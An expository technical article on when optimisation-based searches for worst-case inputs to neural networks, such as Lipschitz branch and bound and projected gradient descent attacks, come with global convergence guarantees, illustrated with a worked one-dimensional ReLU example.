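# Global convergence guarantees for optimisation-based search over neural network inputs

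## Searching a network's inputs for the worst case

Optimisation-based search is a way of testing a neural network against a safety or robustness property. The tester chooses a set of inputs on which the property should hold, writes a formula for the margin by which the network satisfies it at each input, and runs an optimisation algorithm to find the input with the lowest margin. A global convergence guarantee is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, the algorithm will find this worst input, or one whose margin is within a known distance of the lowest. Many of the optimisers that practitioners use on neural networks lack this guarantee. They improve an input by small steps and stop where small steps no longer help, which may be far from the worst input. When such a search finds no failure, the tester cannot tell whether the network has none or the search stopped in the wrong place.

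### The margin and its minimum

Image classification is the standard case. The network takes an image as a list of pixel values x and computes a score for every class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Robustness means that the answer stays correct when the image changes slightly. The margin puts a number on this:

f(x) = (score of the correct class at x) − (highest score of any other class at x)

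The network classifies x correctly when f(x) is positive, and x is a counterexample when f(x) is negative, because another class then has the highest score. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a verification program of the same name, treats each rival class as a separate problem, using the score of the correct class minus the score of that rival. The full margin is the smallest of these differences, so nine such problems are enough for a ten-class task.

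The search runs over an allowed set X, usually all inputs within some distance δ of an image that the network classifies correctly. If the distance is the largest change to any one pixel, every pixel may move by up to δ whatever the others do. If it is the ordinary Euclidean distance, a large change to one pixel uses up the allowance for the rest. The lowest margin on the set is

f* = min f(x) over all x in X

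and its sign answers the tester's question. If f* is positive, the network is correct on all of X. If f* is negative, X contains a counterexample. A value of exactly zero is a tie between two classes, which Li and colleagues count as safe.

The same form fits systems that are not classifiers. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers the testing of cars, aircraft and other machines in simulation, where the input is a series of disturbances in the machine's surroundings. The survey defines a cost function that drops below a threshold exactly when the property fails. Subtracting the threshold from the cost gives a margin. In one of the survey's examples, the property is that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time, and the margin measures how close a simulated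 flight came to violating it.

### Falsification, verification and the gap

Falsification is the search for a counterexample. It need not reach f*, because any allowed input with a negative margin is enough. Verification means proving that no allowed input is a counterexample, which amounts to proving the sign of f*.

Proving safety and disproving it need very different evidence. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define safety as the requirement that every input in the set get the same top class as the original image. A single exception disproves safety, and checking it takes one run of the network, regardless of how the search found it. According to Corso and colleagues, the evidence needed also depends on the kind of property. A concrete example can refute the claim that a bad event never happens, but refuting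 the claim that a good event eventually happens takes a formal argument.

A proof of safety has no such shortcut. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a common test set, has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 images to check, or about 10^236. A proof therefore has to cover whole regions of X at once, by reasoning about how the network computes its scores.

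Ruan and colleagues point out that heuristic attacks may find counterexamples efficiently but cannot establish that none exist. Because testing is often all that is feasible for large systems, Corso and colleagues accept a system as safe if adequate exploration has found no failure, and they expect confidence to grow with more samples. This rule is reasonable for an engineer who has no proof, but "adequate" has no clear meaning until someone can say what the unsearched part of X might still contain.

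The true minimum margin, f*, lies between an upper bound and a certified lower bound. A query is one evaluation of the network at one input. The upper bound is the lowest margin found so far by querying allowed inputs, since f* cannot exceed the margin at any allowed input. (Li and colleagues treat the result of a gradient-based attack as a valid upper bound only when the attack has found a counterexample. In the ordinary sense, the margin at any queried allowed input is an upper bound, though it may be a loose one.) The certified lower bound is a number proved to be no greater than the margin at any allowed input. One way to get it is to replace each nonlinear unit of the network with linear constraints that enclose its behaviour, then minimise the margin under those constraints. The minimum of this looser problem cannot be above f*.

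The gap is the upper bound minus the certified lower bound, and f* lies between the two bounds. The search can stop once the upper bound is negative, because it has found a counterexample, or once the lower bound is positive, because the property then holds on all of X. While zero lies between the bounds, the question is open. Neither verdict requires a small gap. A tester who wants f* itself, say to compare two networks that are both safe, has to shrink the gap to a chosen tolerance epsilon, and the result is then epsilon-optimal.

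Fast lower bounds can fall far below the true minimum, f*. Li and colleagues measured this gap for three methods on ten MNIST digits, with every pixel free to move by up to 0.1. The tightest method, α-CROWN, was 35.5 too low on average, an error about five times the size of f*. When pixels could move by only 0.01, the average error was 0.47. All these bounds are valid, but a bound that is too low by five times f* is negative even when f* is well above zero, so it cannot be used to prove safety.

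### An example in one dimension

A function of a single input is enough to show most of the difficulties:

f(x) = min(0.2 + |x − 0.2|, −0.1 + 3|x − 0.9|), for x between 0 and 1

Each of the two terms is V-shaped, and f equals whichever is lower. The margin falls from 0.4 at x = 0 to 0.2 at x = 0.2, then climbs to 0.65 at x = 0.65, where the two terms cross. It then falls steeply to −0.1 at x = 0.9 and rises to 0.2 at x = 1. The first valley is harmless because the margin stays positive there. Counterexamples exist only between about x = 0.867 and x = 0.933, where the margin is negative. This range is one fifteenth of the interval.

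A small network can compute this function exactly. A ReLU, the most common nonlinear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), four ReLUs are enough to compute the two Vs, a(x) and b(x). Let a(x) be the score of the correct class and ReLU(a(x) − b(x)) the score of the only other class. The first score minus the second is the smaller of a(x) and b(x), which is f(x). The second layer needs two ReLUs, one to compute the wrong class's score and one to carry a(x) through unchanged, making six in all. At x = 0.9, the correct class scores 0.9 and the wrong class scores 1.0.

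The function f is not convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. The line from the bottom of the left valley to the bottom of the right one has height 0.05 at its midpoint, x = 0.55, where f is 0.55. On a convex function, any point that small steps cannot improve is a global minimum, but this need not be true on a non-convex one. A search that starts at x = 0.5 and always moves downhill goes left and stops at x = 0.2, because a small step either way raises the margin. It finds the worst input in that neighbourhood, with a margin of 0.2, but misses the counterexample.

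ReLUs make this search difficult. Each one switches between two slopes, so the margin is piecewise linear and can bend upwards or downwards where the pieces meet. Six units are enough to create two local minima, and real networks have thousands of units or many more. Ruan and colleagues describe the objective as highly non-convex and say that ordinary gradient descent has no guarantees on it. Li and colleagues note that deciding the sign of f* is NP-complete even for ReLU networks.

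### What the tester has to know about the network

Suppose the tester cannot look inside the network and queries the example at six evenly spaced points: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The margins are 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. All are positive, and the smallest, 0.2, is an upper bound on the minimum margin. Joining the six points with straight lines gives a different function with the same six values and a minimum of 0.2, so it is safe everywhere. The tester cannot distinguish the safe function from the unsafe one using these six values alone. More queries would expose this counterexample, but a narrower one could always fit between the queried points.

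Baritompa and Stephens (1996), in *Global Optimization Requires Global Information*, proved that a deterministic algorithm with no global information about the function must sample a dense set, with points arbitrarily close to every point of X, to find the global minimum value. Even if it runs forever, it is not guaranteed to converge only to global minimisers. Adding randomness does not remove this limitation, because the probability of success can be made arbitrarily small by choosing the function.

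The global information that most of the theory uses is a Lipschitz constant. A function is Lipschitz continuous if some number K satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K × (distance between x and y)

for every pair of inputs x and y. K limits how fast the margin can change, and its value depends on how one measures the distance. The smallest K that works is the best Lipschitz constant. In the example the steepest pieces have slope 3, so it is 3. Ruan and colleagues show that feed-forward networks built from the usual layers are all Lipschitz continuous, though a K that is both valid and small may be hard to obtain.

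With K = 3, the same six queries give a much tighter bound. Between two neighbouring query points the margin can fall from each side at a rate of at most 3, so it cannot go below the average of the two queried values minus 3 times half the distance between the points. From 0.8 to 1 this gives 0.2 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.1, at x = 0.9. The other four intervals have lower bounds of 0 or higher, so only this one could contain a negative margin. The certified lower bound is therefore −0.1 and the gap is 0.3, which leaves open whether the margin ever becomes negative. A seventh query at x = 0.9 gives a margin of −0.1, which reduces the gap to zero. The bound was exact because both neighbouring queries happened to lie on the steep sides of the right-hand V. In general it is too low, and the search has to keep subdividing the intervals.

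How a tester can obtain a number like K depends on their access to the network. A tester with white-box access knows the network's weights and architecture, and can compute gradients, enclose units in linear constraints or derive a K. Black-box access allows only queries. Corso and colleagues also call a system a black box if it is too complex to reason about, and in 2020 they put networks with millions or billions of parameters in that class even where the weights are open to inspection.

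The tester also chooses the input dimension, the number of quantities that the search may vary. At a spacing of 0.2, six points cover the unit interval, but the same grid needs 36 points in two dimensions and about 60 million in ten. A colour image from CIFAR-10, another common test set, has 3,072 values, so a search that may alter each of them has dimension 3,072. If the property concerns only rotated copies of the image, the search varies only the angle and has dimension 1, however many pixels the image has. Any guarantee then covers only rotations.

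Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, show that restricting a search to inputs with a fixed pattern can miss harmful ones. They simulate a malicious driver at the head of a line of cars on adaptive cruise control, who tries to make the cars behind crash into one another while staying out of the crash. In their earlier work, the driver had to follow a fixed pattern, such as a sinusoid with adjustable frequency and amplitude, which makes the search two-dimensional. They hoped this restriction would make attacks easier to find. In the newer version, the driver picks any throttle or brake setting at every time step, so the dimension is the number of steps. This search found harmful manoeuvres that the earlier one had missed, and a proof that no sinusoidal pattern causes a crash would not have covered them.

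### Two meanings of "global convergence"

The optimisation literature uses "global convergence" for two properties. Sriperumbudur and Lanckriet (2009), in *On the Convergence of the Concave-Convex Procedure*, define an algorithm as globally convergent if, from any starting point, it converges to a point that meets a necessary condition for being optimal. "Global" refers to the choice of starting point. They call the term a misnomer and stress that it does not imply convergence to a global optimum.

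The gradient of a smooth, unconstrained function is zero at a global minimum, but also at local minima and maxima. Any point where the gradient is zero is called a stationary point. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that this is why convergence results for non-convex functions generally concern how fast the gradient shrinks to zero. According to *Optimization for deep learning* (2019), a common form of classical convergence theorem shows only that every limit point of the sequence is stationary, so the sequence could still have several limit points or diverge. Convergence of the function values alone is an even weaker result, because any decreasing sequence that is bounded below converges.

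On the one-dimensional example, downhill search with shrinking steps is globally convergent in this first sense because it ends at the bottom of a valley from every starting point. The bottoms of the two valleys are kinks with no gradient, so the condition there is that the slope changes from negative to positive. The search ends in the shallower valley from every starting point below 0.65.

In the second sense, "global convergence" means that the algorithm reaches the global minimum. *Adaptive State-Dependent Diffusion for Derivative-Free Optimization* (2023) uses the term this way and proves that a randomised, gradient-free method converges in probability to the global minimum. A tester who wants the worst input needs this kind of convergence, and the term has only this meaning from here on.

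## What a convergence guarantee can promise

When a search ends without a counterexample, the conclusion the tester can draw depends on the method. *Complete search in continuous global optimization and constraint satisfaction* (Neumaier, 2004) sorts global optimisation methods into four classes by how strictly they approach the optimum.

An incomplete method uses heuristics and has no safeguard against getting stuck in a local minimum. Downhill search from a single starting point is incomplete. If it stops at x = 0.2 in the one-dimensional example, the tester learns only that f* is at most 0.2.

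An asymptotically complete method reaches a global minimum if it runs forever, either with certainty or with probability one, but the tester cannot tell from the run when it has reached one. After any finite number of queries, the tester can conclude no more than with an incomplete method. Adding a million useless queries to the start of an asymptotically complete method would leave it asymptotically complete, so the guarantee implies nothing about the first million queries.

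Assuming exact arithmetic, a complete method finds a value within a chosen tolerance ε of the global minimum f* in finite time and proves that it has done so. If the lowest margin it finds is u, then f* is at least u − ε, and the property holds on all of X whenever u is greater than ε. This conclusion depends on the method's assumptions. For example, if the Lipschitz constant used is too small, the search still finishes normally, but the bound may be false.

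A rigorous method keeps the guarantee even when the computer rounds numbers. Neumaier makes an exception for nearly degenerate problems, where the error may exceed the tolerance.

Papers on neural network verification use "complete" and "incomplete" differently from Neumaier. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) calls an algorithm unsound if it can only disprove some of the false properties, incomplete if it can only prove some of the true ones, and complete if it can settle them all. A gradient attack is therefore unsound in that paper's terms and incomplete in Neumaier's. The "incomplete verifiers" in the full title of *Fast and Complete* (2020) are programs that quickly compute a valid lower bound, which proves safety whenever it is positive. No method that is incomplete in Neumaier's sense can prove safety. From here on,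 "complete" and "incomplete" have Neumaier's meaning.

### Kinds of convergence

Let u_k be the lowest margin among the first k queries and z_k the input that produced it. A theorem may guarantee that the value converges, u_k → f*, or that the input does, meaning the distance from z_k to the set S of worst inputs goes to zero. If the margin is continuous and X is closed and bounded, convergence of the value implies convergence of the input in this sense, although z_k may keep jumping between points near different worst inputs.

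At any finite time, a search can have found a margin close to the minimum at an input far from the worst one. Suppose the left valley of the example were deeper, with its bottom at −0.099. A search that stopped there would have a margin within 0.001 of f*, but its input would be 0.7 away from the worst one. That distance matters to an engineer who wants to study the worst input, but not to a tester who only wants to know whether the network is safe.

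For a randomised method, convergence with probability one means P(u_k → f*) = 1. Some theorems may only establish convergence in probability, which means that for every ε > 0, the probability that u_k is more than ε above f* tends to zero. The two are equivalent here because u_k is the lowest margin found so far, so it stays within ε of f* once it gets there.

Neither bounds how long the search may take. In the example, counterexamples fill one fifteenth of the interval, so k uniformly random queries miss them all with probability (14/15)^k, which is about one half for 10 queries and 0.1% for 100. This calculation requires the fraction 1/15, and a tester who knew that would already know that the network is unsafe. If the range of counterexamples were a thousand times narrower, 100 queries would miss it more than 99% of the time, and the theorem would still hold.

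"Finite time" can also mislead. By the definition of a limit, every convergent method gets within ε of f* after some finite number of queries N. This helps only if the tester knows N in advance or can recognise the moment. A rate with known constants provides that knowledge. If the tester cuts the unit interval into k equal pieces and queries the centre of each, no input is further than 1/(2k) from a query, so

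u_k − f* ≤ K/(2k)

With a valid K, the tester can subtract the right-hand side from u_k to get a certified lower bound. The tester can't do this with a theorem that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k if the constant is unknown.

*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) compares finding a good point with certifying it. After every query, the algorithm must output a recommended point and an error certificate, a number that must bound the error for every function with the given Lipschitz constant K. The paper counts the queries until the recommendation is within ε of the optimum, and separately the queries until the certificate drops to ε. Flatter functions make a near-optimal point easier to find but harder to certify. On a constant function, one query finds an optimum, but certifying it takes roughly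 (K/ε)^d queries in d dimensions, because only a fine grid can rule out a hidden bump. With K = 3, ε = 0.1 and d = 10, that is about 6 × 10^14 queries.

Some methods maintain a certified lower bound l_k alongside u_k throughout the run. These "anytime" bounds are valid whenever the tester stops the search, even if the budget runs out while the gap between l_k and u_k is still large.

| Property | Formula | What follows if the first k queries find no counterexample |
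|---|---|---|
| Lowest margin converges | u_k → f* | Only f* ≤ u_k |
| Best input converges | distance(z_k, S) → 0 | Only f* ≤ u_k |
| Convergence with probability one | P(u_k → f*) = 1 | Only f* ≤ u_k |
| Within ε after N queries, N unknown | u_N − f* ≤ ε | Only f* ≤ u_k |
| Within ε after N queries, N known | u_N − f* ≤ ε | Once k ≥ N, f* ≥ u_k − ε; safe if u_k > ε |
| Known rate | u_k − f* ≤ r(k) for every k | f* ≥ u_k − r(k); safe if u_k > r(k) |
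| Known rate, with probability 1 − α for a chosen k | P(u_k − f* ≤ r(k)) ≥ 1 − α | As for a known rate, at confidence 1 − α |
| Anytime bounds | l_k ≤ f* ≤ u_k for every k | f* ≥ l_k; safe if l_k > 0 |
| Converging anytime bounds | as above, and u_k − l_k → 0 | As for anytime bounds; the search will also settle the sign in finite time unless f* = 0 |

### Anytime bounds at work

*ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) gives a simple method with converging anytime bounds, meant for networks with few inputs. It is a form of branch and bound, which splits X into boxes, bounds the margin on each and discards those that cannot contain the minimum. The method evaluates the margin at the centre of each box. This value is an upper bound on the minimum, and subtracting K times half the box's diameter gives a lower bound for the whole box. The lowest of these lower bounds is a certified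 lower bound for X. The method then splits the boxes with the lowest lower bounds, because they are the most likely to contain the minimum and they keep the overall bound low.

The search converges because the upper and lower bounds differ by at most ε on any box with a diameter of at most 2ε/K. Enough splitting must therefore bring the overall gap down to ε.

Run on the one-dimensional example with K = 3, splitting one box at a time, the method produces these bounds:

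| Queries | Upper bound | Certified lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −1.000 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 0.250 | −0.500 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.250 | −0.400 | 0.650 |
| 7 | −0.025 | −0.400 | 0.375 |
| 9 | −0.025 | −0.175 | 0.150 |
| 11 | −0.081 | −0.175 | 0.094 |
| 13 | −0.081 | −0.119 | 0.038 |
| 15 | −0.095 | −0.119 | 0.023 |
| 17 | −0.095 | −0.105 | 0.009 |

Every row is a true statement about f*, which is −0.1. The seventh query, at x = 0.875, finds a counterexample. A tester who wants f* to within 0.01 needs ten more queries.

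### Deciding the sign without finding the minimum

For verification, Entesari and colleagues let the search stop as soon as either bound determines the sign of f*. The table shows the saving when the network is unsafe. The example also shows the saving for a safe network if every margin is raised by 0.3, which makes f* equal to 0.2. The search makes the same queries, and every bound rises by 0.3. After nine queries the lower bound is 0.125, which proves safety while the gap is still 0.15.

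The branch-and-bound algorithm of Bunel and colleagues normally discards a box when its lower bound exceeds the best upper bound. For verification alone, they start the upper bound at zero, so the algorithm can discard any box with a positive lower bound. In the safe version of the example, after five queries, the two boxes covering the left half of the interval have lower bounds of 0.2 and 0.3, and the upper bound is 0.55. Verification can discard both boxes because neither can contain a counterexample, but a search for f* has to keep them because either might contain the minimum.

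The saving in queries grows quickly with the input dimension d. For a margin that equals 0.5 everywhere, with K = 3, certifying the minimum to within 0.01 takes on the order of 300^d queries, by the formula of Bachoc and colleagues. Proving that the margin is positive needs a precision of only 0.5, or about 6^d queries. In two dimensions, that is about 90,000 queries against 36. If the true minimum were 0.01, the saving would disappear, because the proof would also need a precision of 0.01.

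The method cannot settle the question when the minimum f* is exactly zero. Once a complete search has reduced the gap to ε, the lower bound must be positive if f* is greater than ε, and the upper bound must be negative if f* is less than −ε. If f* is between −ε and ε, the bounds may lie on either side of zero and leave the question open. A smaller ε narrows this range, but the range always includes zero. In the example, adding 0.1 to every margin makes f* zero, at x = 0.9. The search halves its boxes forever but never queries 0.9, so the upper bound stays above zero and the lower bound stays below it.

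This limit comes from using a tolerance. The example network has four linear pieces, and a linear function on an interval takes its minimum at one end. Evaluating the margin at the five end points (0, 0.2, 0.65, 0.9 and 1) therefore gives f* exactly, whether or not it is zero. Methods that split a ReLU network into its linear pieces can also find the minimum exactly, apart from rounding error, but they need access to the weights and work only on piecewise linear networks.

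For functions without that structure, *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) relaxes the question so that a numerical method can always answer it. When asked whether any input has a margin of zero or less, the procedure answers either that none does or that some input has a margin of at most δ, a tolerance the user picks. If f* lies between 0 and δ, both answers are true and the procedure may return either. Deciding such questions exactly is impossible in general once formulas contain the sine function, but the relaxed problem is decidable on bounded sets for a wide range of functions. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) covers statements that a property holds for all inputs. Its algorithm decides either that the statement is true or that a slightly stronger version of it is false.

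Gao and colleagues defend the relaxed answer by arguing that a system can hardly count as safe if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. This argument works well for two aircraft, whose margin is a distance, but is weaker for a classifier's scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies the margin by 1,000 without changing any classification, so a tolerance on the margin means little until someone relates it to a change in the input. A tester should also not report the second answer as a failure, since the input it is based on may have a small positive margin.

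### Two classifications of guarantees for AI systems

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) classifies verification methods by the guarantee they give. Methods with exact guarantees determine whether the property holds. One-sided guarantees give a lower or an upper bound, which may or may not be enough to prove the property. Converging guarantees give both bounds and improve them as the computation continues. Statistical guarantees attach a probability to the claim.

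Exact methods mostly translate the network into constraints and pass them to a solver. They are complete in Neumaier's sense but often not rigorous. According to the survey, one solver, Reluplex, has produced false results, which may come from its floating-point arithmetic. Converging methods have anytime bounds. DeepGame, a converging method covered in the survey, bounds the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. It treats the problem as a game in which one player picks features of the image and the other alters them. It uses one tree search to find upper bounds on the size of that change and another to find lower bounds.

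The survey's scheme and Neumaier's overlap only partly. Neumaier's four classes don't include one-sided bounds, because a method can compute such a bound without searching for a minimum. The survey's four guarantees don't include asymptotically complete search. Huang and colleagues require a verification technique to provide a provable guarantee for its results, and a search that would succeed only if it ran forever provides no such guarantee when it stops. Statistical guarantees differ from asymptotically complete search, though both involve probability, because they apply to a finite run.

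Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, allow for search that converges in the limit. Their position paper argues that AI systems in safety-critical uses should come with quantitative guarantees. A verifier would produce these guarantees by checking the system against a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. They rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check.

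Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated tools that choose new inputs using the system's internal states. All are incomplete in Neumaier's sense. A level 6 verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 7 adds guidance from inside the system, such as gradients, so that the search starts where failures seem most likely. Both levels are asymptotically complete. A level 7 search may find failures sooner, but a tester who finds none can conclude no more than at level 6. Level 8 adds a formula for how much of the space the verifier has covered at a given time. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Formal proof is the case where that probability is zero.

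Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. This correctly separates guarantees about an infinite run from guarantees about the run that took place. Their formal definition of a guaranteed safe system is looser, since it also accepts an asymptotic guarantee from a verifier. A system could meet that definition with a level 6 verifier whose finite runs establish nothing about the worst input.

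### Covering the inputs and bounding the minimum

Level 8 concerns the share of the space covered, while worst-case testing needs a lower bound on the margin. A search can cover the inputs fully, by a reasonable measure, and still miss a counterexample. One coverage measure in the survey by Huang and colleagues groups inputs that activate the same ReLUs and requires one test per group. The example network has four such groups, one for each linear piece. Queries at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.97 test all four and return margins of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.11. Coverage is 100% and every test passes, but x = 0.9 is a counterexample with a margin of −0.1.

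A tester can also bound the minimum from the margin's formula, without querying anything. The margin in the example is the smaller of 0.2 + |x − 0.2| and −0.1 + 3|x − 0.9|. An absolute value is never negative, so the margin is never below −0.1, which here is its exact minimum.

What links the two is a limit on how much the margin can change between a query and its neighbours. Define the covering radius ρ_k as the greatest distance from any allowed input to the nearest of the first k queries. The worst input then lies within ρ_k of some query, and the margin at that query is at most f* + Kρ_k. It follows that

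f* ≥ u_k − Kρ_k

For the six evenly spaced queries, with ρ = 0.1 and u = 0.2, this gives −0.1, as before. Huang and colleagues likewise observe that testing one input per box becomes a search with a provable guarantee if the boxes are small enough relative to the network's Lipschitz constant.

The argument needs only a modulus of continuity, which is a weaker requirement than a Lipschitz constant. For any desired output precision, the modulus gives a distance within which two inputs have outputs that differ by no more than that precision. Gao and colleagues use it to choose a grid so fine that the margin changes by less than δ/4 between any input and its nearest grid point, then evaluate the margin at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If all the computed margins exceed δ/2, the true margin is above δ/8 everywhere and no counterexample exists. If any computed margin is δ/2 or less,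 the true margin at that grid point is below δ, which justifies the other answer.

Without such a rule, a level 8 verifier can cover 99.9% of the inputs and still have no lower bound on f*, since the margin in the remaining 0.1% could take any value. When there is a rule, the largest uncovered distance matters more than the uncovered share, because in a high-dimensional space a region with a tiny share of the volume can still be wide enough for the margin to fall below zero.

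## Gradient attacks, random restarts and simulated annealing

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack for testing image classifiers. It needs white-box access because each step uses the gradient of the margin, a list of numbers giving how fast the margin rises as each pixel value rises. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, describe the common version, in which every pixel may change by up to a fixed limit. The search runs as follows:

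1. Start at the original image or at a random input in X.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at the current input.
3. Move every pixel up or down by a fixed step α, in the direction that lowers the margin according to the gradient.
4. If a pixel is now further from its original value than the limit, set it to the limit.
5. Stop if the margin is negative. Otherwise return to step 2, until the budget of steps runs out.

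In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

x_{t+1} = P(x_t − α sign(∇f(x_t)))

where "sign" replaces each number in the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, and P is the projection, which sends a point outside X to the nearest point of X. Doldo and colleagues write the attack as maximising a loss instead of minimising the margin, but the steps are the same.

PGD often finds a counterexample quickly. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps on an undefended ImageNet classifier, but some images took thousands. The usual advice is to allow at least 1,000 steps per image. If PGD uses all its steps without finding a counterexample, what the tester can conclude depends on where gradient steps are guaranteed to lead.

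### What gradient descent converges to

The convergence theorems are about a slightly different method, which moves by the gradient itself and not by its signs:

x_{t+1} = P(x_t − η∇f(x_t))

They assume that X is convex and that the margin is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. They measure progress by the gradient mapping

G(x) = (x − P(x − η∇f(x))) / η

which equals the ordinary gradient when the step stays inside X. At the edge of X, it leaves out the part of the move that the projection cancels. G is zero exactly at the stationary points, where a gradient step goes nowhere.

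With a step size of η = 1/(2L), each step lowers the margin by at least 3‖G‖²/(8L). Since the margin cannot fall by more than f(x_0) − f* in total, the smallest ‖G‖ over T steps must satisfy

‖G‖² ≤ 8L(f(x_0) − f*) / (3T)

Four times as many steps therefore halve the bound on ‖G‖. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a version for gradients with random errors. Its bound has an extra term for the errors, which does not shrink with more steps if the size of the errors stays fixed.

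These theorems bound how far a point is from being stationary, but not how far its value is from f*. *On Asymptotic Linear Convergence of Projected Gradient Descent for Constrained Least Squares* (2021) notes that every stationary point is a global optimum when the function and the set are both convex. A linear classifier meets that condition. If the change to each pixel is limited separately, a single sign step the size of the limit reaches the worst input for a two-class linear classifier. When the margin is non-convex, the search can stop at any local minimum and still satisfy the theorems.

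Even this limited guarantee does not cover the attack testers run. A ReLU network's margin is not smooth, because its slope jumps where a unit switches on or off. Sign steps are also a problem, because their length does not shrink as the gradient does. According to *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), sign steps amount to gradient descent with a step size that depends on the current gradient, which can prevent convergence even on convex functions. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) proves convergence to stationary points for a smooth version of its attack and treats the sign steps used in practice as an approximation.

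In the one-dimensional example, PGD starting at x = 0.5 with α = 0.08 visits 0.42, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.18. The slope at 0.18 is negative, so the next step goes back to 0.26, and the search alternates between these two points forever. It never reaches the bottom of the left valley at 0.2 or the counterexamples around 0.9.

Because each step depends only on the current input, a search that returns to an earlier input will repeat itself forever. Doldo and colleagues found many such cycles on real classifiers. The cycles lay on the boundary of X, typically where the gradient keeps pointing to a better input outside the set and the projection keeps moving the search back. Stopping as soon as an input repeats gives the same result as using up the budget, and it reduced their computation by up to 96%. A cycle proves only that this run would never have found a counterexample, and one may still exist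 among the inputs that the run did not visit.

PGD also stalls where the gradient is small. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) bounds the progress of a version whose steps have length at most α. If the loss is smooth with constant L, τ steps can raise it by no more than

α(‖g_0‖ + ‖g_1‖ + … + ‖g_{τ−1}‖) + τLα²/2

where g_t is the gradient at step t. A network that is nearly flat around the original image can therefore survive the attack and still have a counterexample elsewhere in X.

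Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, PGD usually gives a robust accuracy (the share of images that stay correctly classified under attack) within 1% of the figure from a group of attacks that needs much more computation. This is good evidence that PGD is a strong attack for the computation it uses. It doesn't show how close either figure is to the true robust accuracy, because all the attacks may miss the same counterexamples.

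### Networks on which gradient steps provably succeed

For some special networks, theorems do guarantee that gradient steps find a counterexample. Most of them concern random networks, whose weights come from a bell-shaped distribution, as they do before training starts. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give a short version of the argument for a network with one output, whose sign is the predicted class. They prove that three facts hold with high probability:

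- The output at the original input is at most a in absolute value.
- The gradient there has length at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient then has length at least 2C/3 throughout this neighbourhood. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output changes sign. Daniely and Mehalel also replace the continuous path with a single gradient step and prove that this step succeeds with probability at least 0.95.

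These steps are small because a and C do not depend on the input dimension d, while a typical input has length about √d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) explains this geometrically. The output may be very complicated over distances comparable to √d, but it is almost linear over much shorter distances, and the nearest change of sign lies well within this almost linear range.

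Each theorem has its own conditions on the network. Bubeck and colleagues treat two-layer networks whose width grows more slowly than exponentially in d. For ReLUs, the width must also be somewhat larger than d. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, remove the upper limit on width and allow several fully connected layers. They need the output to be nearly linear only along the gradient. In their main theorem for two layers, the chance of success tends to one as the width and dimension grow, but the theorem gives no rate. Daniely and Mehalel extend the result to convolutional networks, but they need a fixed number of layers, layers that get narrower by a constant factor, and a smooth nonlinearity, which rules out ReLU.

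Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, study PGD itself, with ordinary gradient steps and a Euclidean limit on the change. Their network has two layers, random weights and a smooth activation similar to the ReLU. They prove that PGD keeps making progress inside X, ends up on its boundary, avoids saddle points there and comes close to an optimum, though only a local one, in a polynomial number of steps. The width must be at least of order d^{5/2}, or about 17 million units for a 784-pixel MNIST image, ignoring constants. The allowed change must also shrink as the width grows.

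*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single gradient step also produces adversarial examples for trained networks if the training is "lazy", meaning that a very wide network learns its task while its weights stay close to their random starting values.

Ordinary training can move the weights much further, and then nothing guarantees the three facts the argument depends on. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives a condition for a gradient step to work on a ReLU network. On each linear piece, the distance to a change of sign is the size of the margin divided by the length of the gradient, so a step of about that length works if the piece extends far enough. In the one-dimensional example, the margin at x = 0.8 is 0.2 and the slope is −3, so the margin should reach zero at about 0.867. The linear piece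 continues to 0.9, so a slightly longer step finds a counterexample. At x = 0.5, the margin is 0.5 and the slope is 1, which predicts a zero at x = 0. But that piece ends at x = 0.2, below which the margin rises again, so the step fails.

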